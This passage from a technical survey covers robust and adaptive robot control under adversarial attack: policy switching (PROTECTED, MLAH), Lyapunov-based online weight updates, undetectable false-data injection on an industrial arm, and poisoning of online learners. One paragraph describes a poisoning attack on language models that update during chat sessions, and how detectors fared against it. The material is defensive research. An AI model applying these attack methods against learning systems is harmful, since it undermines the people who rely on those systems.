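$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\widetilde{\mathrm{Regret}}(T)\big]}{T} \ \le\ 2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is $2\sqrt{5 \times 1.609/800} \approx 0.20$ of the maximum return. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Policies in the set | After 100 episodes | After 800 | After 10,000 |
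|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 100 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.43 |

A bound above 1 is useless, because no policy can lose more than the maximum return. With five policies, the bound is above 1 for the first 32 episodes. It describes the worst possible sequence of attackers, so a robot will usually learn faster than the bound implies.

The limit also doesn't cover policies outside the set. To account for those, the defender has to add the optimality gap, the largest amount by which an outside policy could beat the best policy in the set against any one attacker. A large set tends to have a small gap but takes longer to learn from. The defender therefore wants few policies, each useful against some attacker that the others handle badly.

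### How PROTECTED builds the set

A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the other policies does at least as well against every attacker. Dominated policies only slow down learning, so PROTECTED looks for non-dominated ones. For example, a policy that earns 70% without an attack and 45% under attack is dominated, because running the fast policy from the earlier example a quarter of the time and the cautious one otherwise earns 70% and 50%. A policy that earns 80% and 55% is not dominated. Against an attacker who strikes in half of the episodes, it averages 67.5%, while the fast and cautious policies each average 60%.

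Training adds one policy at a time. Given policies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^k$, the ideal next one is

$$\pi^{k+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{\omega}\ \max_{\nu}\ \Big(J(\pi,\nu) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi',\nu)\big]\Big)$$

where $\omega$ ranges over the mixtures of existing policies. The new policy should be the one with the largest advantage that even the best mixture can't remove. In the example, that advantage is 7.5 points. Training stops when it falls below a chosen threshold $\delta$, and Liu and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many rounds. They also prove that if each round has a unique solution, the procedure ends with at most one policy more than the smallest set with no gap.

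The software can't solve this problem exactly, so it trains a new policy and an attacker together. At each step it finds the existing policy that does best against the current attacker. It then adjusts the attacker to widen the new policy's lead over that existing policy, and adjusts the new policy to earn more reward against the attacker. This trains the attacker to find situations where a new specialist would be useful, whereas ordinary adversarial training trains it to do as much harm as possible. The training only approximates the ideal procedure, so the proofs don't strictly cover the policies it produces.

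Some problems require a very large set of policies. Liu and colleagues construct one with two states and two actions, in which the attacker chooses at every step whether to show the true state or swap the two. Any set with fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, then has a gap of at least 1/4. The maximum return is $H$, so this lower bound is only a quarter of one step's reward, or 0.25% of the maximum in a 100-step episode.

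### Results on four simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested PROTECTED with five policies on a simulated hopper, walker (Walker2d), HalfCheetah and ant, the same kinds of robot that Xiong and colleagues used. The attacker could change each observed number by 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the robot. Liu and colleagues compared PROTECTED with ATLA-PPO, PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO, which each produce a single robust policy.

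The first of the four attacks adds random changes. The second, RS, is a heuristic attack based on a learned estimate of future reward. The other two, SA-RL and PA-AD, each train an adversary by reinforcement learning, and PA-AD is usually the stronger of the two. Each table cell gives PROTECTED's average return, then that of the best competing single-policy method in the same column.

| Robot | No attack | Random | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
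|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3652 / 3616 | 3653 / 3633 | 3332 / 3277 | 2526 / 2390 | 2896 / 2579 |
| Walker2d | 6319 / 4178 | 6309 / 4244 | 5916 / 4093 | 6085 / 3770 | 5803 / 2722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7095 / 6289 | 6297 / 6215 | 5457 / 5319 | 5089 / 5365 | 4411 / 4269 |
| Ant | 5769 / 5596 | 5630 / 5558 | 4683 / 4339 | 4524 / 3822 | 4312 / 3164 |

PROTECTED scores highest in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is HalfCheetah under SA-RL, where WocaR-PPO scores 5365 and PROTECTED 5089. On the ant under PA-AD, PROTECTED scores 4312, 36% more than the best rival's 3164. Several of its other leads are small. On the hopper under PA-AD, for example, the standard deviation of its return is 723, more than twice its lead.

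These scores seem to describe the robot after the mixture weights have settled. In the learning phase, which Liu and colleagues show separately, the best policy in the set emerged within 800 episodes against each attacker they tried.

The attack was adaptive. The attacker knew all five policies and knew that the robot would find the best one, so it solved

$$\min_\nu\ \max_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\omega}\,J(\pi,\nu)$$

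and looked for the one attack that leaves the robot no good choice. For each defence, Liu and colleagues trained 108 adversaries with different settings and reported the strongest. That is a more thorough search than most of the run-time defences in the previous section received.

### How much of the gain comes from switching

On Walker2d, PROTECTED beats the best rival by 51% even when nobody is attacking. This gap suggests that its individual policies are better, whatever the switching adds. To control for this, Liu and colleagues put the three rival policies into one set and let EXP3 choose among them in the same way. The table compares returns under PA-AD. Its last two columns show the best of 21 training runs, whereas the other PROTECTED figures are medians.

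| Robot | Best single rival | Three rivals with EXP3 | PROTECTED | Rivals' best run | PROTECTED's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2579 | 2627 | 2896 | 3284 | 3057 |
| Walker2d | 2722 | 3158 | 5803 | 4239 | 6052 |
| HalfCheetah | 4269 | 4328 | 4411 | 4579 | 4533 |
| Ant | 3164 | 3246 | 4312 | 4273 | 4406 |

Switching among the three rival policies raised their return by 16% on Walker2d and by less than 3% on the other robots. Part of even this small gain may arise because a single attack now has to work against three different policies. Most of PROTECTED's advantage therefore comes from the policies that its training procedure finds. Liu and colleagues don't report how the best of those five policies performs when used alone, which would have isolated the effect of switching.

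The best-run columns point to another explanation. On the hopper and HalfCheetah, the best rival run did better than PROTECTED's best, and on the ant it came close. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary robust training often gets stuck at a mediocre solution, and that seeking policies that differ from the earlier ones helps it escape. A developer who does 21 training runs and picks the best might get much of the benefit with one policy, except on Walker2d.

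The same appendix table gives PROTECTED's median as 4239 on Walker2d and 4273 on the ant, which contradicts the main results. Each number is identical to the result of the best WocaR-PPO run on the same robot, so both are probably copying errors.

The number of policies made little difference. Under the PA-AD attack, the ant scored 4303 with three policies, 4312 with five and 4338 with seven. Three policies were also enough to beat the median competing method on every robot.

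Training takes about twice as long as for the competing methods. On the ant, the first policy trained for 5 million steps. Each later policy started from the previous one and trained for half as many steps, for a total of 15 million across five policies. The extra work during operation is negligible, because the robot runs one policy at a time and updates five numbers after each episode. The networks in these tests were tiny, though, and training and storing five versions of a VLA would take far more compute and memory.

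### Attackers who come and go

Liu and colleagues also tested PROTECTED on the ant against an attacker who switches PA-AD on and off. In one series, the attack followed a fixed cycle, with periods from 1,000 episodes down to 100. In another, the attack had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 of switching on or off every 50 episodes. The mixture weights shifted visibly after most changes, and PROTECTED's average return stayed above those of WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO in every test. But PROTECTED outperforms both methods on the ant with and without an attack, so it would probably have had higher returns in these tests even if its weights had hardly moved.

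The theoretical bound holds for any sequence of attackers, but it only compares the robot with the best single policy over the whole sequence, and that policy may be mediocre. If an attacker strikes in half of the episodes, the fast and cautious policies both average 60%. A robot that always switched in time would average 80%, but the bound only compares the robot's performance with the 60% average.

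EXP3 also gives old episodes as much influence as new ones. After 500 episodes without an attack, the fast policy's estimated total averages 500 and the cautious policy's averages 300. Once the attack starts, the fast policy gains 0.2 per episode and the cautious one 0.6, so the cautious policy needs another 500 episodes to catch up. An attacker who understood this could wait a long time, attack until the robot adapted, and then stop. The tests used a clock and a random number generator to time the attacks, and neither responded to the robot's mixture weights.

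### What the robot has to provide

In the simulator, the reward comes from the robot's true state, which the attacker can't alter. A real robot has to measure its own success. If it estimates its walking speed with the same sensors that the attacker falsifies, the attacker can make a bad policy look good. Suppose two policies earn true returns of 0.8 and 0.4, and the attacker inflates the second one's recorded return to 0.9. EXP3 will settle on the worse policy, and its regret measured in recorded returns will still be within the theoretical bound.

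The defender therefore needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the attacked inputs. For a robot arm, this could come from a scale under the container or a person checking the result. EXP3 uses only the total for each episode, so a single "succeeded" or "failed" at the end is enough.

This defence also needs many episodes. If each takes a minute, 800 take more than 13 hours and 10,000 take about a week. The attacker has to remain active for long enough to be worth adapting to. This may suit a warehouse arm that repeats one task thousands of times, but it doesn't suit a surgical robot that performs a few dozen sutures on one patient.

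The hardest requirement is that the robot survives its mistakes, because EXP3 learns that a policy is bad only by running it. For five policies, the bound allows a total regret of about 160 full returns over 800 episodes and 567 over 10,000. If a bad choice makes the robot fall at once and earn nothing, the guarantee allows up to about 160 extra falls in the first 800 episodes. A simulated ant restarts after each fall, but on hardware a fall could damage a robot as heavy as ANYmal or hurt someone.

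Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, switch between candidate controllers without knowing which are stable, assuming that at least one is. Their algorithm keeps the size of the system's state within a limit that depends on the disturbances, and its regret against the best stable candidate grows more slowly than the number of steps. They tested it on simulated quadrotor flights and compared it with a batched version of EXP3. The guarantee rules out errors that grow forever, but a drone can crash even when its errors are bounded. They also do not consider an attacker who falsifies the controller's observations.

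### The 2018 hierarchy

Switching between policies under attack predates PROTECTED. In 2018, *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, by Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, proposed the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH). It has two sub-policies, a nominal one for normal conditions and an adversarial one for periods of attack. A third network, the master, determines at each step whether to switch between them. All three keep learning while the robot operates, whereas PROTECTED's policies are fixed after training.

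The master sees only how each sub-policy's results compare with what that sub-policy expected. For one step, this advantage is

$$\zeta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward that the sub-policy expects from state $s$. Suppose it expects 50, receives 1, and then expects 49. With $\gamma = 1$ the advantage is zero and nothing is amiss. If it then expects only 40, the advantage is −9, and a run of such values suggests that something has changed. The master doesn't need to know what sort of attack is under way, since any successful attack lowers the reward.

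Havens and colleagues trained the system on simulated tasks in which an attacker added random noise to the observations for part of the time. The noise was centred on zero in some attacks and biased to one side in others. In their main table, the master was an oracle that always knew whether an attack was under way. The table gives returns from attack-free test runs during training, as fractions of the return of a policy trained without attacks. In every row the attacker was active about half of the time, and the average length of an attack can be calculated from the switching probabilities in the paper.

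| Average length of an attack | One ordinary policy | Two sub-policies with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 20 steps | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 5 steps | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 2 steps | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Because the sub-policies were separate, attacks during learning did not spoil the robot's normal behaviour. In the training runs, which included attacks, the benefit was much smaller for short attacks (0.76 against 0.75 for two-step attacks). These figures measure the benefit that perfect detection would bring, not how well the learned master detects attacks.

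One reviewer of Havens and colleagues' NIPS paper wanted to see the learned master's overall performance next to the oracle's, and called the uniform noise attacks crude. The reviewer also noted that the master can detect an attack only after the reward has dropped, which is a serious delay if rewards are rare. Havens and colleagues acknowledge the delay. Rare rewards may also help the attacker hide. If $r_t$ is zero at most steps, the advantage depends almost entirely on $V$, which the sub-policy computes from the falsified states. Havens and colleagues expect false states that keep the advantage looking normal to be hard to find, but they didn't test an attacker who searches for them.

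*Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens et al., 2019) tested the learned master in a 21 by 21 grid world where the attacker shifted or mirrored the agent's coordinates. The agent usually learned to use one sub-policy for each condition. Under the mirror attack, the second sub-policy learned to move the opposite way from what the false position suggested. Sometimes the master chose the wrong sub-policy and recovered only after a run of poor rewards. When the attacker switched more often than every 250 steps, these failures became rarer but typical rewards dropped, apparently because the master could no longer tell the two conditions apart.

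MLAH can react within an episode, while PROTECTED can react only after the episode ends. However, PROTECTED needs no step-by-step reward signal, and its proof covers any sequence of attackers.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, apply the idea to a simulated drone that has to avoid moving obstacles. They train a set of policies by mixing an adversary's action into the drone's own in different proportions, and choose among them with discounted Thompson sampling. The software keeps a probability distribution for each policy's chance of doing well, draws one number from each distribution and runs the policy with the highest number. Before each update, it multiplies the old evidence by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.99, evidence from 100 rounds ago counts for about 37% of its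 original value, so fewer than 500 new episodes can outweigh 500 old ones.

Their reward signal is also different. For each policy $k$, the software measures the distance $d_k$ between the values that the ordinary policy's network estimates on clean observations and the values that policy $k$'s network estimates on attacked ones. The policy with the smallest distance gets a score of 1, and the others get $d_{\min}/d_k$, so distances of 2, 4 and 8 give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The scores are available before the end of an episode. But the calculation needs the clean observation, which a robot under attack doesn't have. The scores also depend on the networks' estimates rather than on what happened to the drone.

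Panda and Guo report that, under PGD attacks and falsified position data, the system produced shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than existing robust methods. They also claim to prove that it is "antifragile", meaning that attacks improve its performance. The proof starts from the fact that the expected reward is always at least as large as another quantity, and differentiates both sides to conclude that the reward rises. This doesn't follow, because the reward can fall while staying above that quantity.

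Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, show how much faster a robot could learn with better information. They assume that after each choice the controller learns what the disturbance and the cost function were, so it can calculate what every other candidate would have cost without trying it. The regret grows as $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for $N$ controllers, while EXP3's bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt N$, which is about 2.2 for five policies and 10 for a hundred. Their algorithm also limits how often it switches and keeps the state bounded. To use this against an evasion attack, a defender would need a trustworthy record of the true observations after each run, and a simulator good enough to replay the run with the other policies.

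There appears to be no published hardware trial of policy switching against evasion attacks. PROTECTED, MLAH and the drone system all ran in simulation, where mistakes cause no physical damage and the controller always receives the true reward.

A developer may also be able to avoid switching. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single policy against attacks whose strength is set separately for each state. Each attack is as strong as possible while keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case return and the normal return achievable. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the policies withstood a wide range of attack strengths, kept their ordinary performance, and did better than policies trained at a fixed or random strength. Such a policy needs no reward signal in operation and no trial runs with bad policies. It can't adapt to an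 attack that training didn't cover, but a switching robot can't do much either unless one of its stored policies happens to handle that attack.

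## Adjusting a controller's network weights during operation

PROTECTED adjusts only mixture weights, but a controller can also change its network weights while the robot moves. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026), flight engineers took up this idea in the 1990s to cope with faults and unusual flying conditions. Some researchers now propose it as a defence against attacks.

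### A simulated arm that learns under attack

Rahimi and Ziaei (2022), in *Reinforcement learning-based optimised control for tracking of nonlinear systems with adversarial attacks*, simulated an arm with one joint that moves according to

$$\ddot q + 2\dot q + 10\sin q = \tau$$

Here $q$ is the joint angle and $\tau$ is the motor torque. The inertia is 1, the damping is 2, and the gravity term $10 \sin q$ is the torque needed to hold the arm still at angle $q$.

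The method treats control as a game between the controller and an attacker. The controller sets the torque to keep an accumulated penalty low, and the attacker chooses a disturbance $v$ to raise it, with a deduction for large disturbances. An exact solution usually cannot be found, so the software learns an approximation while the arm moves. It adjusts three sets of weights at once, for the expected penalty, the torque and the worst attack. All three use the same 12 nodes, each of which responds most strongly to inputs near its centre. The centres are evenly spaced between −4 and 4. The weights settled after about two seconds of a 20-second run, and the arm followed its target path.

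The attack enters the equations of motion:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + v, \qquad \dot x_2 = -2x_2 - 10\sin x_1 + \tau + v$$

with $x_1$ as the angle and $x_2$ as the speed. In the right-hand equation, $v$ acts as an extra torque. In the left-hand one it shifts the angle directly, which no motor can do. Neither changes what the controller measures, because it always receives the true angle and speed. The paper's abstract mentions attacks on the outputs, but its model has no separate measured output that an attacker could falsify. The experiment is therefore closer to the pushes on ANYmal than to an evasion attack.

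Rahimi and Ziaei don't state the size or shape of $v$, and they report no run with a non-learning controller. Their controller knows the equation of motion exactly, so it learns the cost of errors, not the behaviour of the arm. They omit the stability proof for lack of space and report no hardware tests.

Two details in the formulas cast further doubt on the result. The theory requires a cost function that penalises every kind of error, but because the arm has a single motor, the cost function as written penalises only errors in speed. The formula for the estimated attack also changes sign between the derivation and the learning rule. If the simulated attack followed the version in the learning rule, it pushed the arm towards its target.

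### Deriving an update law

The missing proof would normally follow a standard pattern, which Emami and colleagues apply to drones, satellites and aircraft. The same arm can illustrate it, this time with a developer who doesn't know the damping or the gravity term. The arm then obeys $\ddot q = \tau + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ contains everything unknown. The network estimates $\Delta$ as $\hat W^\top \mu$, where $\mu$ lists the outputs of its nodes and $\hat W$ holds the weights that change. Even the best possible weights $W^*$ leave a remainder $d$:

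$$\Delta = W^{*\top}\mu + d, \qquad |d| \le D$$

The remainder includes any outside push that the network can't predict from the arm's state. The derivation then takes five steps.

1. Let $e = q - q_d$ be the difference between the angle and its target, and combine it with its rate of change in $s = \dot e + \lambda e$. If $s$ stays at zero, $e$ dies away.
2. Choose the torque $\tau = \ddot q_d - \lambda\dot e - ks - \hat W^\top\mu$, where $k$ is the feedback gain. With $\tilde W = \hat W - W^*$ as the error in the weights, this gives $\dot s = -ks - \tilde W^\top\mu + d$.
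3. Define a Lyapunov function, a single number that is zero only when all the errors are zero: $V = \frac{1}{2}s^2 + \frac{1}{2\Gamma}\|\tilde W\|^2$. The constant $\Gamma$ is the learning rate.
4. Compute how fast $V$ changes:

$$\dot V = -ks^2 + sd + \tilde W^\top\Big(\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}\dot{\hat W} - \mu s\Big)$$

5. Nobody knows $\tilde W$, so choose the update that makes the bracket zero:

$$\dot{\hat W} = \Gamma\mu s$$

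This is the update law. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to the activity of its node, both of which the controller can compute. What remains is

$$\dot V = -ks^2 + sd \ \le\ -|s|\,\big(k|s| - D\big)$$

so $V$ falls whenever $|s|$ is larger than $D/k$. With $D = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, that threshold is $0.5/5 = 0.1$. At $|s| = 0.2$, for instance, $V$ falls by at least 0.1 per second.

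Below the threshold, $V$ may rise again, so the error can sometimes leave the region. The inequality still guarantees that the root mean square of $s$ over a long run is at most $D/k$. With $\lambda = 2$, the root mean square of the angle error is then at most 0.05 radians, or about 3°.

This guarantee holds against an attacker who pushes the arm, but it depends on the size of the push. Raising $D$ from 0.5 to 5 widens the region from 0.1 to 1. The defender can raise $k$ to compensate, until the motors reach their limits or sensor noise makes the arm shake.

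Deeper networks give the same kind of bound. Lutes, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Online-Learning Deep Neuro-Adaptive Dynamic Inversion Controller for Model Free Control*, used a four-layer network that learned the dynamics of a simulated two-link arm within a 10-second run. Their error bound is the network's approximation error divided by the smallest feedback gain. They call the method model-free, but its control law requires knowledge of how torque affects acceleration. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025) extends the argument to many layers by adding each layer's weight errors to the Lyapunov function.

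### Why the weights need a limit

The proof keeps the tracking error small, but it doesn't keep the weights small. Take a network with a single node whose output is $s$ itself, and a constant disturbance of 0.5. The weight then acts as extra feedback gain. The error settles near $0.5/(5+\hat W)$, which is never exactly zero, so the weight keeps growing:

$$\dot{\hat W} = \Gamma s^2 \approx \frac{0.25\,\Gamma}{(5+\hat W)^2}$$

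With $\Gamma = 30$, the total gain rises from 5 to about 43 after an hour and 125 after a day. The tracking error shrinks as the gain grows, so an operator would think the arm was improving. But if the loop has a delay of 0.02 seconds, it becomes unstable once the gain passes about 79, which happens after six hours.

Leakage prevents this by constantly pulling the weights back towards zero:

$$\dot{\hat W} = \Gamma\,(\mu s - \sigma\hat W)$$

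With $\sigma = 0.001$, the weight in the example stops at about 3.5. In the general proof, leakage adds a term to $\dot V$ that becomes strongly negative when the weights are far from $W^*$, so the weights stay bounded. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) proves such a bound for any positive leakage, and notes that without leakage a persistent remainder may make the weights grow without bound.

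Leakage reduces accuracy because it also pulls correct weights toward zero. If the ideal weights have a length of 10, the guaranteed bound on the long-run error in $s$ rises from 0.1 to $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.02} \approx 0.17$.

Projection, a cruder method, stops a weight from moving past a preset limit, so the developer has to know roughly how large the correct weights are. Lutes and colleagues use a hard limit of 1,250. A dead zone stops all learning while the error is below a threshold such as $D/k$, so it requires an estimate of $D$.

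Emami and colleagues compared several of these methods on a simulated transport aircraft. With 20 nodes, the weights seemed to settle even without these methods. Leakage raised the average pitch-rate error by 60%, a dead zone raised it by 66%, and a variant that scales the leakage with the tracking error raised it by only 19%. With 70 nodes, the weights drifted under the plain law, and all three methods prevented this.

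### A false joint angle

The guarantees so far assume that the controller measures the true angle. Suppose instead that an attacker adds a constant offset $b$ to the reading, so that the controller receives $y = q + b$. The measured angle then obeys

$$\ddot y + 2\dot y + 10\sin(y-b) = \tau$$

This is still an equation for an arm with an unknown gravity term, and the network can learn $10\sin(y-b)$ as easily as $10\sin y$. The proof holds with $y$ in place of $q$, so the measured error shrinks into the same small region, and the arm itself settles near $q_d - b$.

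In this case learning can make matters worse. Suppose the target is 0.5 radians, the offset is 0.1, $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 2$. The table compares a fixed controller with the correct gravity formula to a controller whose network has finished learning.

| At rest | Fixed controller | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Measured angle | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| True angle | 0.486 | 0.400 |
| Error that the controller sees | 0.086 | 0 |
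| Size of the true error | 0.014 | 0.100 |

The fixed controller computes the gravity torque for the wrong angle, which leaves a measurable error that an alarm could detect. The learning controller removes this mismatch, and so removes the only sign of the attack. The fixed controller's true error is small partly by chance, since it would be 0.091 with ten times the feedback gain. Even then, its measured error would be 0.009, while the learning controller's would be zero.

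No update rule can fix this, because the same readings could come from an accurate sensor on an arm whose base is tilted by 0.1 radians. The controller should relearn how gravity acts on the arm if the base is tilted, but not if the sensor is under attack. To tell the two cases apart, it needs information from outside the loop, such as a second angle sensor that the attacker can't reach or a camera that watches the arm.

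If two angle sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With a third sensor, and an attacker who controls only one of the three, the two that agree are right. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) develops this kind of reasoning for linear systems and shows that a controller using such an attack-resistant estimate can keep the system stable.

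*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a controller that makes test movements. It combines alarms from several detectors to infer which sensors an attacker controls, chooses movements whose results would differ depending on which sensors are compromised, and switches off the sensors it judges unreliable. On an inverted pendulum, it performed much better than methods that only give outliers less weight, especially in long attacks. In the arm example, a test movement helps only if the controller compares the result with a gravity formula that it has not relearned from the falsified readings.

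### The attack on a real arm

Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, tested a stronger version on a FANUC industrial arm with six joints, which had to draw a smiley face. Their attacker sits on the network link and alters both the speed commands $u$ and the joint readings $q$:

$$\tilde u = S_u u, \qquad \tilde q = S_x q + d_x$$

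The arm's joints move at the commanded speed, so the readings change at the rate $S_x S_u u$. If $S_x S_u$ is the identity matrix, the readings respond to commands exactly as they would without an attack. The attacker must also choose $d_x$ so that the initial reading matches the arm's true starting pose, which requires knowing that pose but nothing about the controller. If the attacker only adds an offset, the initial reading is wrong, and an operator who knows where the arm started could notice.

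The controller included an adaptive estimator of $\hat\beta$, the factor by which an attacker may have scaled the commands. A projection kept $\hat\beta$ between a small positive limit and 1, which means no attack. When Ueda and Blevins cut the commands to a quarter and left the readings unaltered, $\hat\beta$ converged to the correct value and the arm drew the face as intended. The average error rose from 1.7 millimetres without an attack to 2.3 millimetres because the estimate took time to converge.

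They then scaled the readings by the inverse factor to match. They prove that $\hat\beta$ now converges to 1 whatever the attacker does to the commands. The observed error was 1.7 millimetres, the same as in the clean run, while the real arm drew a face of the wrong size. Attacks that mirrored the drawing or mixed up the joints went equally unnoticed. (The paper appears to print the two scaling factors the wrong way round, since its offset of 30° fits the starting pose only if the readings are multiplied by four.)

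This is the clearest hardware test of online adaptation against an attacker, although the software adapts a single number rather than a network. Adaptation almost completely corrected an attack on the commands but had no effect on one that also targeted the readings. The result depends on the joints responding simply to speed commands. Ueda and Blevins say that more complicated dynamics don't fully prevent such attacks, but their experiment didn't test this.

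### Poisoning the updates

Unlike a fixed controller, a learning controller doesn't recover as soon as its readings are correct again, because the attack has changed its weights. In the arm example, the network has learned a gravity torque that is about 0.9 too low at the target angle. When the attacker removes the offset, the arm could sag by up to 0.09 radians until the network relearns. An attacker who switches the offset on and off every few seconds could keep the network permanently out of date.

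The damage from false readings can also be delayed. A node with a local response learns only when the arm is near the node's centre, so false readings during a rare movement corrupt weights that the controller will not use or correct until the next such movement. Leakage helps by erasing corrupted weights, though it erases good ones too. With $\Gamma = 30$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, an unused weight loses about 63% of its value in 33 seconds.

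Researchers have studied this kind of attack mostly outside robotics. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treats the learner as the system the attacker controls and the altered data as the control input. The attacker doesn't know what genuine data will arrive, but in the paper's experiments it did nearly as well as one who knew.

Image classifiers that adapt during use have the same weakness. The defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested adapt to each image separately, but in the usual form of test-time adaptation, parameter changes carry over to later images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers a model that serves honest and malicious users together, and measures the attack by the errors it causes for the honest users. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) points out that an attacker can steer the updates by altering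 some of the inputs, without access to the training data or the stored weights.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) describes an attack on language models that update their weights during a session. The attack uses only ordinary chat messages, and it succeeded more often than in matched sessions without updates. Most of this increase disappeared when the model updated on unrelated text instead, so it came mainly from what the model had learned rather than from updating itself. A filter on incoming messages flagged every attack before the final request. Another detector, which measured how surprising the text was to find unsafe adaptation, missed every successful attack on one of the models.

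Most work on poisoning controllers concerns data that an attacker alters before the controller is built. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) finds that small, well-chosen changes to the recorded data can make the resulting control loop unstable. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) constructs changes meant to destabilise the system whichever controller the designer derives from the data, within stated assumptions. A controller that updates online keeps collecting such data, so an attacker gets many more chances to alter it. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) mentions one study of the online case, by Chekan and Langbort, who poisoned an adaptive controller for linear systems. Their remedy was to increase the uncertainty the controller assigned to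 what it had learned. There appears to be no published test of an attacker poisoning the online weight updates of a real robot.

A developer can limit the damage by capping the torque the network can contribute. If the cap is 2 in the arm example and the rest of the controller is accurate, poisoned weights can shift the resting arm by at most $2/(k\lambda) = 0.2$ radians. But the cap also prevents the network from learning a gravity torque of up to 10, so the developer has to supply most of the gravity formula beforehand.

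### Adapting to a changed robot

The evidence for adjusting weights during operation is stronger for changes in the robot itself than for attacks. From 1999 to 2009, NASA and Boeing tested neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. Emami and colleagues write that in flights from 2006 to 2008, a network that kept learning in the air improved pitch control under structural damage. Results were mixed for control-surface faults, and in some cases interaction between the pilot and the controller caused rolling oscillations. Results improved after the engineers added a form of leakage and dead zones.

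Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Adaptive Jacobian Controller for Soft Robots*, tested online updating on soft, air-driven silicone robots 45 millimetres long. Their controller is linear, with a few small matrices that the software refits after each movement. They compared it with a recurrent neural network with fixed weights, then changed the control frequency from its usual 10 Hz, the robot's stiffness, or its shape, using a layer of adhesive to imitate a manufacturing fault. The table shows average errors in millimetres when the robots traced a spiral, with three runs of each test.

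| Condition | Fixed network | Online updating |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| 8 Hz | 3.34 | 1.29 |
| 15 Hz | 2.55 | 1.14 |
| Softer robot | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Stiffer robot | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Adhesive on the outside | 1.82 | 1.07 |

The updating controller's errors stayed below 1.3 millimetres throughout, while the fixed network's almost tripled at 8 Hz. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from updating, because Chen and colleagues never ran their own controller on the changed robots with updating switched off. They made that comparison in simulation on an unchanged robot, where the error was 8.61 millimetres without updates and 8.46 with them. The simple linear form may therefore account for much of the advantage.

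*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) describes a controller that recovers from faults by updating only one layer of its network. It proves that the tracking error and the weight error both shrink to within fixed limits. Updating one layer also gives a poisoning attacker fewer weights to corrupt, though the paper is about faults.

### Updating large policies

Similar methods exist for VLAs, but their guarantees are much weaker. The Lyapunov proofs require a target path and a measured error at every moment, and a VLA that has to put a bowl on a plate has neither. Developers therefore need a substitute signal for the VLA to learn from.

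*TTT-VLA* (2026) updates only a latent prompt, a small set of numbers that the model takes as an extra input, and keeps the rest of the network frozen. The robot collects data in its current surroundings and adjusts the prompt to do better on an auxiliary task that needs no human demonstrations. Freezing the network limits the harm a bad update can do, but some prompts can still change a policy's behaviour a great deal, as the attacks with misspelled instructions showed.

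*VANE* (2026) tested this kind of update on another VLA and found it unreliable even without an attacker. An update that helped in one setting could hurt in another, and an unchecked update could leave the policy worse than before. VANE's own method learns by predicting the robot's future camera views, so its training signal comes from ordinary operation. An attacker who controls the camera images therefore also controls the training signal.

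The most direct test on real robots is *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The method estimates the robot's progress through the task at each step and uses that estimate as a reward to adjust the policy while the robot works. The paper reports higher success in unfamiliar scenes, both in simulation and in the real world, but this doesn't show that the method resists attacks. A progress estimate based on falsified images would mislead the updates, just as falsified returns mislead PROTECTED.

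A developer who wants online updates despite this can keep a copy of the original weights, test each update on recorded inputs from a trusted source, and restore the original weights if the updated policy does worse. This would catch the unreliable updates that *VANE* describes and the cruder poisoning attacks, but not an update that does harm only in situations missing from the recordings.

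## Corrupted weights in deployed robot models and how to protect them

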